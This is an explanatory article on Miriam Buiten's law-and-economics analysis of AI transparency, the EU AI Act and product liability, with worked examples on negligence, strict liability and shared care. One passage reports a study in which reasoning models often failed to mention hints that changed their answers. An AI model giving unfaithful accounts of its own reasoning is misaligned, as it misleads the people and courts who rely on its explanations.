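# Miriam Buiten on Regulating AI and on Product Liability for AI

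## Who is Miriam Buiten, and how does she analyse the law?

Miriam C. Buiten is Professor of Law and Economics at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland. Scholars in this field analyse legal rules by looking at the incentives they create and their total cost to society. Since 2019 Buiten has used this approach to ask what the law can usefully require of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and who should pay when they cause harm. She writes mainly about the European Union, which has been legislating on both questions for most of that time.

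### Career

Buiten took separate bachelor's degrees in economics and Dutch law at Erasmus University Rotterdam, followed by a European master's in law and economics at Hamburg and Bologna. She then returned to Rotterdam for a doctorate, which she completed in June 2017, according to the University of St.Gallen's *Appointment* (2025). Her dissertation was on harmonisation, the replacement of differing national rules with common EU ones, which is also an issue in liability for AI. Her CV, in the University of St.Gallen's *Miriam Buiten*, lists a traineeship in 2016 and 2017 with the Digital Single Market Task Force of the European Commission's competition department.

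Buiten became a junior professor at the University of Mannheim in June 2017 and moved to St. Gallen as an assistant professor in February 2020. In 2024 she completed her habilitation at Mannheim (the post-doctoral qualification that German-speaking universities traditionally expect of their professors) and received the Latsis Prize for her research on platform regulation. She became a full professor on 1 February 2025. She is also a research fellow at the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, and writes reports for it addressed to regulators, the European Commission and industry. In 2026 she co-founded St. Gallen's Center for Law & Tech, which will officially launch on 11 December, according to the University of St.Gallen's *Professor Buiten*.

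The other half of her work is on platform regulation, and Oxford University Press is to publish her book on it, *Beyond Safe Harbours: A Duty of Care in Platform Liability*. Her main writings on AI are a 2019 article on transparency, a 2021 CERRE report on EU liability rules with Alexandre de Streel and Martin Peitz, and a 2024 article on defective AI. The publication list in the University of St.Gallen's *Law in the Digital Economy* also includes a 2023 journal article with the same two co-authors, "The Law and Economics of AI Liability".

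### The economics of an accident

Suppose that a self-driving car hits a bystander. The car's producer had earlier decided how much to spend on testing whether its software recognises people in the dark. Buyers will pay less for a car they know is dangerous to its passengers, so the producer has a reason to protect passengers even without any law. The bystander has no part in any sale, so without the law the producer can ignore the cost of harming them. Economists call such a cost to outsiders an externality. A duty to pay damages makes the producer bear that cost.

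More care by the producer is not always better, because care also costs money. The figures below are invented and are all per car sold. Expected harm is the probability of an accident multiplied by the size of the loss.

| What the producer does | Cost of care | Expected harm to bystanders | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic testing only | €0 | €100 | €100 |
| Adds night-time testing | €30 | €40 | €70 |
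| Adds night-time testing and a second sensor | €60 | €25 | €85 |

Night-time testing costs €30 and avoids €60 of harm, so it is worth having. The second sensor costs another €30 but avoids only €15 of harm. The middle row is therefore best for society, even though some accidents still happen. American lawyers call a version of this comparison the Hand formula, after Judge Learned Hand. He reasoned in a 1947 case that omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is smaller than the probability of injury (P) times the loss (L), or B < PL. A producer that never had to pay damages would stop at basic testing, where its own costs are lowest.

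Other people could also have prevented the collision. The operator, who owns or uses the car, can clean the sensors, install updates and keep the car off roads it cannot handle. The bystander can look before crossing. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 for placing accident costs on whoever can avoid them most cheaply, a party now often called the least cost avoider. If the software fails to recognise pedestrians at night, that party is the producer, who can correct every car with a single update, while thousands of owners can do little except watch the road. If the producer issued the update months ago and one owner never installed it, that party is more likely to be the owner. In many accidents, both could have taken useful precautions, so looking for a single least cost avoider is too simple.

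The law has two basic ways of making the producer pay for harm. Under fault-based liability, or negligence, the producer pays only if it took less care than the law required. Under strict liability, it pays however careful it was. In the simple model, the producer takes the same care under both rules. A strictly liable producer bears the full amount in the last column, so it chooses the €70 row. Under negligence, if courts require night-time testing, the producer spends €30 on testing to avoid owing €100 in expected damages. The producer bears the remaining €40 of harm under strict liability, while the bystanders bear it under negligence.

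That €40 of expected harm also affects how many cars are sold. Economists distinguish care from the activity level, which is how much of a risky thing people make or do. Suppose a customer values the car at €50 more than it costs to build, leaving safety aside. Under negligence, a competitive price includes only the €30 for testing, so the customer buys the car and gains €20. Bystanders bear €40 of expected harm, which leaves society €20 worse off. Under strict liability, the price includes the full €70, so the customer doesn't buy. The American economist Steven Shavell set out this argument for strict liability in 1980. He also set out its limit, which is that no liability rule gives both injurers and victims the right activity level. For example, a pedestrian who can count on full compensation has no financial reason to walk less beside dangerous roads.

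If a customer who goes without a self-driving car drives an ordinary car instead, and drives it less safely than the self-driving car would have, bystanders are no better off. Having fewer self-driving cars is an improvement only if whatever replaces them does less harm, or if the people who cause harm with the replacement also pay for it. The activity-level argument is therefore weaker for a technology that makes an existing activity safer than for one that adds a new danger.

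The analysis so far assumes a well-informed court. To apply a negligence rule properly, a judge must know roughly what the table contains: which precautions were available, what each cost and how much harm each would have avoided. An expert can supply this information for a worn brake pad. For a driving system trained on millions of recorded journeys, the relevant precautions include the choice of training data and the design of the tests, and the producer holds most of the evidence. Courts cannot require a kind of care they cannot observe, so a producer facing only a negligence rule has little reason to provide it. Strict liability leaves the weighing of precautions against harm to the company, which knows most about its own options. The court then needs to establish only the size and cause of the harm.

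Even under strict liability, the cause of an accident can be hard to establish, such as whether the software failed to see the pedestrian or the owner had switched off a warning. Strict liability may also bring more claims, since more victims can win, even if each case is simpler to decide. The choice between the two rules therefore depends largely on facts about evidence, which vary from one kind of AI system to another.

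### Why product liability lies in between

Lawyers often describe product liability as strict, in the sense that the injured person need not show that anyone at the company was careless. Economists use "strict liability" to mean that the producer pays for every harm its product causes, and product liability does not go that far. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the current EU directive requires the claimant to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them. A defect is, roughly, a lack of the safety that the public is entitled to expect.

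How strict the rule is in practice depends on the kind of defect. If one car leaves the factory with a cracked camera lens and hits someone because of it, the car is clearly worse than others of its model, and the producer is liable even if its inspections were excellent. That is close to strict liability. But if every car runs the same software, and that software sometimes fails to recognise a person pushing a bicycle at night, there is no better car of that model to compare it with. To call the design defective, a court has to decide how safe the software could and should have been. This involves much of the same inquiry into precautions and their costs as a negligence case, although the court is judging the car rather than the conduct of the people who built it.

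If the court decides that the software was as safe as the public could expect, the producer pays nothing and the bystander bears the loss, just as under negligence. Product liability for designs therefore has the same weakness as negligence over activity levels, because the price of the car does not include the harm done by cars that were not defective. This matters in practice for AI systems because a producer usually distributes many copies of one design, and most disputes are likely to concern that design.

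### Rules before harm and rules after it

Liability is only one way to move a producer towards the middle row of the table. Lawmakers can also require the night-time testing directly and forbid sales without it. Safety regulation of this kind applies before any harm occurs (*ex ante*, in legal terms). Liability applies afterwards (*ex post*) and influences behaviour only because producers foresee having to pay damages.

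Shavell compared liability and regulation in 1984. Liability works well where companies know more about their risks than the authorities do, because it lets the companies choose their precautions. It works badly where whoever causes the harm could not pay for it. A start-up with €1 million in assets has little reason to fear a €50 million judgment more than one for €1 million. Liability also fails where victims do not sue, perhaps because each loses little or because nobody can trace the harm to its source. Regulation can help in those cases if the regulator knows what to require. With a new technology, the regulator often does not know, and a rule that prescribes the wrong test costs money without preventing accidents.

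Most legal systems use both safety regulation and liability, and the two interact. Under the current EU directive, for example, breach of a mandatory safety requirement can lead a court to presume that a product was defective. A vague or badly chosen safety rule can therefore distort liability cases too.

### EU law from 1985 to December 2026

The EU adopted its first Product Liability Directive (PLD), Directive 85/374/EEC, in 1985. Its drafters had physical goods in mind, and lawyers later disagreed over whether software counted as a product. In 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on AI, and the European Parliament passed a resolution in which it called for a liability regime for operators of AI systems. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz presented their CERRE report during this debate, in March 2021. Later that year the Commission proposed the AI Act, a regulation that sets duties according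 to an AI system's risk.

In 2022, the Commission proposed a new PLD and an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims over AI easier to bring. According to Buiten's page at the University of St.Gallen, these proposals adopted many of the report's suggestions, though the page is not an independent account of her influence. The EU adopted both the AI Act and the new PLD, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, in 2024. The Commission withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

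The new PLD, which expressly covers software, entered into force on 8 December 2024 and gave member states until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The original text applied to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A correction in the Council of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed this to "after 8 December", so the directive also covers products that reach the market on the 9th. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so courts will apply both directives for years.

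Transposition is well behind schedule. In late summer, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no progress that the firm could find. Germany has since finished too. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October 2026, and the law was published on 27 October. Austria had a ministry draft but still no government bill on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). At least four of the 27 states have therefore finished, and some others probably did so during the autumn.

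Residents of a state that misses the common deadline are worse off than that deadline suggests, because a directive binds governments, and an injured person cannot normally rely on it directly against a private company. National courts must read existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law. The finished laws will also differ between states. Reed Smith notes that Finland will continue to hold producers liable for defects that nobody could have discovered when the product was released, while Germany generally excuses them. This difference may matter a good deal for AI, because its failures often surprise its makers.

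The withdrawn directive still has some political relevance. In a parliamentary debate on 22 October 2026, Socialist and Green members asked for new AI liability rules. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook, although Stanciuc points out that parts of it are not yet in force. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, had said at a summit in Dublin the week before that the Act was enough to address the risks of autonomous AI agents, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*.

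Both replies concern rules that apply before harm occurs. The AI Act can lead to fines and safer systems, but it doesn't give the bystander in the road a claim for compensation. The new PLD gives the bystander a claim against the producer if the car was defective. A claim against an operator who used the car carelessly still depends on national law, which differs from country to country.

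## What should the law require of AI before harm occurs?

In the late 2010s, the usual proposal was to require transparency. A UK House of Lords committee said that AI systems with a substantial impact on someone's life should be acceptable only if they could give a full and satisfactory explanation of their decisions. The White House and the European Parliament made similar calls. In *Towards Intelligent Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Buiten (2019) asked what such a law would require producers to disclose and whether recipients could use the information.

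### Why "AI" is a poor basis for a rule

A transparency law for AI has to define AI, and Buiten found no suitable definition. John McCarthy, who coined the term in the 1950s, described the field as the making of intelligent machines, which leaves "intelligent" undefined. Comparing machines with humans doesn't help much, because people then call a machine intelligent when its results seem intelligent to them. Their judgment also changes over time. In the 1980s, researchers counted chess programs as AI, but since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, chess has come to seem like an easy problem for computers.

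Autonomy has the same weakness, though it seems more objective. Most people would agree that a self-driving car is autonomous and an ordinary car is not, but they might disagree about a car that only keeps its distance from the one in front. If a law applied to "autonomous" systems, the maker of that car would not know whether it had to comply, and the courts would end up defining AI.

Buiten proposed focusing on algorithms rather than the label "AI". An algorithm is a set of instructions for a computer, and a machine-learning algorithm works out its own rules from data instead of following rules that programmers wrote. Focusing on algorithms makes the risks easier to name, which was her purpose. She wasn't calling for a separate body of algorithm law, and the term doesn't settle what a law should cover, since a spreadsheet also runs on algorithms.

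Her reason comes from an older dispute about the internet. In 1996 the American judge Frank Easterbrook compared "cyberlaw" to a "law of the horse". He argued that a lawyer could collect cases about horse sales, horse kicks and horse doctors, but would learn more by studying contract and tort. Lawrence Lessig replied in 1999 that the internet had distinctive features, and that lawyers who understood them would learn something about regulation in general. Buiten draws on both arguments. She thinks lawyers should look to existing fields of law before inventing rules, because those fields may already contain the solution to a problem that looks new. But lawyers still need to know how algorithms change decision-making to recognise which old problem they face.

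### Three places where a learning system goes wrong

Buiten described supervised learning, in which programmers give a computer many examples with the answers attached. The computer uses these examples to derive a decision model, a set of rules for turning inputs into outputs. The programmers then test the model on further cases before anyone relies on it, but errors can enter at each of these stages.

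The data may reflect an unequal society. If few women hold a certain job, a hiring algorithm may learn the rule that men make better candidates, and more data of the same kind will not correct that rule.

Testing can miss differences between an AI system's training examples and the real world. One program outperformed dermatologists at spotting skin cancer in photographs, but it had learned mostly from pictures of white skin and might do worse for patients with darker skin. Tests that also included few pictures of darker skin would not reveal the problem.

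A decision model may rely on connections that nobody noticed. A lender can delete ethnicity from its records, but if ethnicity correlates with home address, a sophisticated model can infer ethnicity from the address. With a large dataset, the lender may not be able to find and remove every such proxy in advance.

Some failures involve more than one of these stages, but the division is still useful to a court, which has to turn a general duty of care into specific precautions. The court can ask whether the producer checked how it had sampled the data, tested the system under realistic conditions and looked for proxies.

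### Who can supply an explanation, and who can use it

Buiten uses "transparency" to mean tracing how particular factors led to an outcome in a specific case. Ideally, an explanation identifies the main factors, shows whether changing one would have changed the decision, and accounts for different results in similar cases. Even a perfect explanation can give only statistical correlations, not a motive, because the algorithm has no motives.

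A law could require transparency about an AI system's inputs, its decision process or its outcomes. The inputs are the data used for training, testing and operation. Producers can usually supply this data, and an expert can search it for bias. Transparency about the decision process is much harder to provide, because developers often cannot explain how a deep neural network reaches its results, and the source code of a system that keeps learning shows it only at one point in time. Outcomes can be checked without understanding the model, for example by submitting the same loan application twice with different addresses and comparing the answers.

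Buiten tested these options in two legal settings. One is a negligence claim, in which the claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. Suppose a diagnostic program misses a patient's tumour. Outcome transparency adds little, because the patient already knows that the output was wrong. To show a breach, the patient must find out whether the training images lacked similar cases or the model relied on something irrelevant. That takes information about the inputs and the decision process, which producers find hardest to explain. Causation is also difficult to prove, because the program only advised a doctor. The company may also argue that it could not have foreseen the error, since designers partly intend learning systems to behave in ways they cannot predict.

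A human witness can answer follow-up questions, but Buiten wrote that an algorithm cannot refine its explanation during a lawsuit without more training data, so a transparency law would have to specify from the outset everything a court might need. Language models can now answer follow-up questions about their own outputs, but their answers may be inaccurate. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints to test questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models may behave differently, but a court would be unwise to rely only on a model's account of itself. Rerunning the system with one input changed gives better evidence, if the producer has kept the version that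 caused the harm.

Buiten's other setting is a breach of fundamental rights, such as discrimination by a hiring algorithm. Suppose a program shortlists 200 of 1,000 male applicants and 100 of 1,000 equally qualified women. A list of its inputs won't settle whether it discriminates, because other data can act as a proxy for sex even when sex is left out, and including such data doesn't prove that the program disadvantaged women. A rejected applicant with access to the model could vary the inputs and compare the results. Buiten thought it might be considerably more workable to let the outcome statistics suffice. In some American employment cases, showing that a process disproportionately excludes one race or gender shifts the burden of proof to the employer.

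EU equality law had a way to deal with opaque decisions long before machine learning, which supports Easterbrook's side of the argument. In its 1989 *Danfoss* judgment, the Court of Justice held that if employees could not understand a pay system, and women earned less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate.

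Statistics are less useful to a criminal defendant whose sentence depends partly on a predicted risk of reoffending. They may show that the program overestimates the risk for one racial group, but not whether it overestimated the risk for this defendant. Fundamental rights protect individuals through reasoning and interpretation, while the program generalises from past cases. Buiten accepted that perhaps no form of transparency would meet the standard here. Lawmakers would then have to ask whether a human should make the decision.

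Buiten concluded that the law should require transparency where its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Transparency is more valuable when a decision greatly affects someone other than the decision-maker, when there is reason to suspect an error, and when discovering the error would help. A parole decision therefore calls for more explanation than a film recommendation, for which general performance statistics may be enough. The drawbacks include engineering time, lost trade secrets and a disproportionate burden on small companies. If a system poses great risks and nobody can usefully explain it, the law may have to limit its use.

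Buiten also wrote that transparency could reduce accuracy, because simple models are easier to interpret but can capture only simple relationships. The American computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputed this in the same year, arguing that with structured data, such as criminal records, models that people can read often predict as well as opaque ones. A court that buys an opaque risk score may therefore give up transparency without gaining accuracy. The trade-off is more plausible for images and speech, where deep networks have a clear advantage.

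### Transparency in later EU law

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined AI by a list of techniques, including machine learning, expert systems and statistical methods. Buiten and Pullen (2022), in *Towards a Liability Framework for AI in Europe*, warned that this broad definition risked overregulation and uncertainty. They suggested limiting the scope of AI liability rules to machine-learning algorithms. The final Act dropped the list. It covers machine-based systems that operate with "varying levels of autonomy" and infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions.

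The EU adopted autonomy as a criterion, which Buiten had rejected, but in a form that avoids part of her objection. The Act sets no high threshold of autonomy, so few disputes should depend on exactly how autonomous a car is. The requirement that a system "infers" narrows the scope more, because it excludes software that only executes rules written by people. Most duties then depend on what the system is for. It is still not obvious which systems the definition covers. The definition began to apply on 2 February 2025, and the Commission published guidelines on it four days later, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

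The Act's transparency duties depend on who receives the information, much as Buiten had recommended. Providers of high-risk systems must give the organisations that use them enough information to interpret the outputs. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, and must disclose deepfakes. People significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The EU has not directly postponed this right, but it has postponed until December 2027 the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

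The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant, fully automated decisions. In 2019, Buiten noted that nobody had specified what this meant in practice. The Court of Justice of the European Union partly answered this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit as insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. A court-appointed expert thought she should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, her value on each factor and the intervals behind those values. The expert would also have given her a list of scores that the same rule had produced over the surrounding year, so that she could check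 the result.

The judges required an intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles" that the company had applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough by itself. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. The explanation is meant to let a person understand and challenge the decision, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A company that invokes a trade secret must inform an authority or court, which then balances the interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

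This is close to Buiten's account of a useful explanation, including her doubts about handing over code and her interest in varying the inputs. But the ruling departs from her cost-benefit test, because it entitles a person to an explanation of any automated decision that significantly affects them, even in a dispute over €10 a month and even if the explanation is expensive. A credit score built from a few weighted factors is also fairly easy to explain, and the ruling leaves open how a company should explain a neural network that its own engineers don't understand.

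### The AI Act's risk tiers

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2024) describes four levels of risk in the Act, with high-risk systems split into two groups. The current dates come from the "digital omnibus", amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 and the EU adopted in summer 2026.

| Level of risk | Examples | Main rule | Applies from |
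|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring; apps that create fake nude images of real people without consent | Ban | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for the apps |
| High: listed uses | Recruitment, education, policing | Risk management, data quality, human oversight, assessment before sale | 2 December 2027 |
| High: regulated products | Safety components of medical devices or toys | Largely the same | 2 August 2028 |
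| Limited | Chatbots, deepfakes | Disclosure to the public | 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal | Spam filters | Voluntary codes of conduct | – |

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. It also confirms that if a type and model was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, companies may keep selling it without meeting the new duties until they significantly change its design. Many older systems could therefore remain exempt for years.

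Kretschmer and colleagues objected to some of the duties. They considered the Commission's original demand for training data that were "free of errors and complete" incompatible with basic statistics. They also doubted that human supervisors could catch rare errors, or react fast enough when they did. They wanted to rely mainly on liability instead. The final Act softened the data rule by requiring error-free and complete data only "to the best extent possible", which is more realistic but harder to enforce.

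### Should "high risk" be a general category?

Buiten's main objections to a general high-risk category predate the Act. They appear in *EU liability rules for the age of artificial intelligence* (2021), a CERRE report she wrote with de Streel and Peitz. The report discusses the liability of operators, in particular the European Parliament's idea of strict liability for a list of high-risk systems, so its arguments apply only in part to safety rules.

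They expected the category to be hard to define, because no clear and general criterion separates "autonomous" systems from ordinary ones. They also expected lawsuits over whether a device was AI and whether it was high-risk. Experience with the Act partly supports this. A product's risk level can depend on whether the AI is a "safety component", and the omnibus rewrote that definition because providers could not tell what it covered. Under the new wording, features that only assist the user or improve performance do not serve a safety function, but they still count as safety components if their failure would endanger people or property. The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification in May 2026 and has until August 2027 to finish them.

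The report also objected that a list of high-risk applications may presuppose that AI creates similar risks wherever people use it. This objection is weaker against the Act, because its list names uses such as recruitment, not technologies such as image recognition. General-purpose models are still hard to classify by use, since the same chatbot can suggest a recipe or rank job applicants. The EU therefore added separate duties for the makers of such models, and these duties have applied since August 2025.

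Buiten and colleagues pointed out that sector rules already distinguish between contexts. Cars and medical devices have their own safety laws, which could also include liability rules. If those laws covered most dangerous systems, a general regime would add little. This argument is reasonable for physical injury but weaker for hiring or education, where no authority approves a product before use. Discrimination law does apply to a hiring algorithm, but a rejected applicant usually has to invoke it after the rejection.

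Buiten and Pullen similarly distinguished safety rules from liability. They wrote that the Act's classification might serve as a blueprint for liability rules, but that liability applies "once ex ante regulation has failed". A system the Act classifies as high-risk, they argued, does not necessarily create special problems of proof or responsibility. They thought the Act could relieve some concerns about risky AI. They considered early rules important for facial recognition in public places but possibly premature in other sectors, partly because no consumer product was yet truly autonomous. Driverless taxis and AI agents have since weakened that reason for waiting. Buiten and Pullen also found the proposal vague about what transparent AI meant, and asked whether people should accept slower innovation to make civil claims easier.

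There is little public record of her views on the Act beyond that article. EURACTIV's *The AI Act* lists her on a 2022 panel about the costs for small firms but does not report her remarks. Her homepage at the University of St.Gallen gives only the titles of two talks from 2024, one on the EU Act and one comparing experiences in the EU and Brazil. Her documented concern about small companies comes from the 2019 article. The omnibus has since extended simplified technical documentation, previously available to small and medium-sized firms, to companies with fewer than 750 employees and up to €150 million in turnover.

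The case for general rules rests on the risks that AI systems share. In the omnibus, the EU lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency as risks of the technology in any sector. They resemble the failures of data, testing and decision models that Buiten identified in 2019. If the same failure can occur in a toy and a medical device, shared requirements save each sector's regulator from having to work out its own response, and give people similar protection in both. Buiten and colleagues conceded that a general regime would adapt more easily to fast-changing technology.

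The omnibus moves partway towards the sectoral approach but keeps the common standard. The Commission must specify where equivalent sector rules can replace particular duties under the AI Act. Machinery has moved almost entirely to its own regulation, as the law firm Cooley explains, but the Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. These must protect people to a level consistent with the AI Act.

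## How should liability be divided between those who make AI and those who use it?

In their 2021 report, Buiten and colleagues asked how much of the cost of AI accidents should fall on producers and how much on operators. Google and Vodafone, both members of CERRE, supported the project. According to the report, the companies bear no responsibility for its contents, and CERRE requires academic independence. These assurances do not rule out influence on the report, because both companies have a commercial interest in AI liability. But anyone can check the economic model, and it does not simply favour industry, since it supports strict liability for rare failures that hurt many people at once. In *The law and economics of AI liability* (2023), Buiten, De Streel and Peitz reworked the report as a journal article and evaluated two directives that the Commission had proposed in the meantime.

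### Three gaps in the existing rules

In 2019, a robot vacuum cleaner in the United States stuck to a floor heater, caught fire and burned the house down. If such a fire spread to the house next door, the neighbour might seek compensation. Buiten and colleagues identified three points at which such a claim can fail.

The neighbour may be unable to prove that the owner was at fault. If the manual warned against using the robot near heaters, an owner who ignored the warning looks careless. Without a warning, a court must decide whether it was careless to run the robot near an active floor heater, and whether a radiator on the wall would be any different. The producer also sells the robot as a way to save time, so buyers can reasonably expect it to work unsupervised.

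Fault is especially hard to judge when AI advises a professional. Some cancer-detection tools rarely miss a tumour but often flag healthy tissue. A doctor who dismisses a warning that turns out to be right may be liable, while one who never uses the tool avoids that risk, even if patients would be safer with it. Buiten and colleagues wanted the law to ensure that relying on a proven tool exposes a doctor to no more liability than leaving it unused.

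The second difficulty is proving causation. The robot may have no obvious malfunction, and it may have gone to the heater because of its original programming, its later training or something in the room. The neighbour has to show which of these led to the fire.

The third gap is how to divide responsibility. The producer could have taught the robot to avoid heaters, and the owner could have turned the heater off. As systems become more autonomous, the producer gains more control, but systems that still need supervision depend on both parties. In a fatal Tesla crash in 2018, the driver was playing a game on his phone when he should have been monitoring the car. Buiten and colleagues therefore did not assume that each step towards autonomy makes a product safer. A half-autonomous car may be more dangerous than a fully autonomous one if its driver stops paying attention.

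One can dispute how new these problems are. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, uses the term "technological exceptionalism" for the assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive and that existing liability rules therefore can't handle it. Buiten and colleagues themselves point out that courts already use experts to judge medicines that patients don't understand. An ordinary vacuum cleaner can start a fire too, although a person is normally operating it.

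### How much should a careless company pay?

Damages give a company the right incentive only if the amount it expects to pay matches the harm it expects to cause. Some victims never claim, perhaps because they don't know what injured them or because a lawsuit costs too much. Suppose each victim loses 100 and only 60% claim. With ordinary compensation, the company pays an average of 60 per victim and can ignore the other 40. To correct this, a court would have to award each claimant 100 / 0.6, or about 167. European courts normally award no more than the loss, so helping more victims claim is more realistic.

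The main example in the model is a rare failure that harms many people together, such as a theft of personal data that an AI system should have detected. Suppose that the harm is €1 million. With the best level of care, the failure would have a probability of 1%, but the company saved money on safety and the probability was 5%. Its fault therefore accounts for four of the five percentage points, and it owes that share of the harm:

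(5% − 1%) / 5% × €1 million = €800,000

In general, the damages are (p₀ − p*) / p₀ × X, where p₀ is the actual probability of failure, p* is the optimal one and X is the harm. If the company took proper care, p₀ equals p*, so the damages are zero and the victims bear the whole €1 million. The formula is meant for cases where a court can only compare probabilities. If a court can easily observe the fault itself, Buiten and colleagues would have the victims receive their full loss.

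Under strict liability the company pays €1 million after any failure, yet it has the same reason to be careful:

| Probability of failure | Expected damages, fault-based | Expected damages, strict |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | €40,000 | €50,000 |
| 4% | €30,000 | €40,000 |
| 1% (optimal) | €0 | €10,000 |

Each extra percentage point of safety saves the company €10,000 under either rule, so it keeps improving the system until the next point would cost more than that. In the model, where C is the cost of care, the company stops under both rules when the marginal cost of safety, C′(1 − p₀), equals the harm, X.

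The fault-based formula is harder for a court to apply because it requires both probabilities, and a single data theft is poor evidence of whether the risk was 5% or 1%. The optimal probability is even harder to estimate, because it depends on precautions the company never took. Buiten and colleagues therefore preferred strict liability for failures that are rare and hit many people at once. They called this a "high-risk environment", which is not what the AI Act means by high risk. Where accidents are common and independent of one another, a court can count them, and a company might then pay into a fund if its products caused more than the optimal number.

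The authors accept that strict liability may still fail if a company leaves the market after a rare disaster. Compulsory insurance would protect the victims. The authors think it would also weaken the company's incentive to prevent harm, though an insurer that can observe the company's precautions could restore some of that incentive by basing the premium on them.

Strict liability can also keep a beneficial system off the market. In the last row of the table, even a company that takes ideal care expects to pay €10,000 in damages. Suppose, with invented figures, that it would earn €8,000 after paying for safety but before paying damages, and that its system would also bring €5,000 of benefits to people who pay nothing for it. Society would gain €3,000 from the launch, but a strictly liable company would lose €2,000, so it would not launch. If the unpaid benefits were only €1,000, society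 would lose €1,000 from the launch, and preventing it would be the right result.

The objection therefore depends on how large the unpaid benefits are. In a 2022 working-paper version of *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, Buiten, de Streel and Peitz expected AI to be generally safer than what it replaces. That is plausible for driving, but each product needs its own evidence. They also noted that a state could choose strict liability and support innovation with public money, and that liability can help innovation when it makes buyers trust a new product.

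### When both parties have to be careful

Investigations into the Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019 found that a faulty sensor reading had triggered the aircraft's automated anti-stall software. Buiten and colleagues used the case to illustrate complementary care, where one party's precautions achieve little unless the other is careful too.

Suppose one company makes the sensors of a self-driving car and another writes its software. The probability of an accident is 3% if both are careful and 5% if either is careless, and an accident causes €1 million of harm. If both are careful, expected harm falls by 2% of €1 million, or €20,000, so their care is worthwhile if it costs less than that in total.

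If the two companies split the loss equally, each saves only €10,000 by being careful. Suppose care would cost the sensor maker €12,000 and the software company €5,000 (these two figures are invented). The total of €17,000 is worth spending because it saves them €20,000 together, but the sensor maker won't spend €12,000 to save €10,000. The software company's care is useless without the sensor maker's, so it takes no care either. An equal split can work if the two have equal costs and trust each other. If care is a matter of degree, even companies with equal costs do too little, because each compares the cost of extra care with only half of the harm it prevents. A contract between them does not help much, since it only moves shares of the same €1 million from one to the other.

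One solution is to apply the earlier formula. If either company was careless, each owes (5% − 3%) / 5% × €1 million, which is €400,000. If both were careful, neither owes anything.

| Rule | Expected damages for each if both are careful | Expected damages for each if one is careless | Saving from care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the loss | €15,000 | €25,000 | €10,000 |
| Charge each by the formula | €0 | €20,000 | €20,000 |
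| Charge each the full loss | €30,000 | €50,000 | €20,000 |

The sensor maker now saves €20,000 by spending €12,000, so it takes care. The victim receives €800,000 in total after a careless accident. Charging each company the full loss would create the same incentive, but it would pay the victim twice.

The formula does not solve the problem of trust. If the sensor maker expects the software company to be careless, it has no reason to be careful itself, because the risk will be 5% and it will owe €400,000 after an accident whatever it does. Buiten and colleagues suggested letting each party prove that it took care, and making a party fully liable if it cannot. This is more practical than the formula because a court can examine test records and maintenance logs but, as the authors admit, will rarely know the two probabilities.

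In other cases, only one party needs to take care. Liability should then fall on the least cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply, if the law can identify it. If it can't, the law can make one party liable in advance, and that party can pay the other to take the precaution whenever the other can do so more cheaply. This works between companies that already have a contract, but less well between a producer and thousands of consumers.

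### What operators should answer for

Buiten and colleagues would keep operators liable mainly because a producer does not control where people use its system, whether they install updates or whether they watch it when they should. Operators also benefit from using AI, and a producer that had to pay for every misuse might abandon useful products. The operator's duty of care would cover choosing a suitable system, maintaining it and supervising it. The duty to supervise would shrink as the system's autonomy grows and disappear if the operator can reasonably expect it to work alone, but the operator would still have to maintain it.

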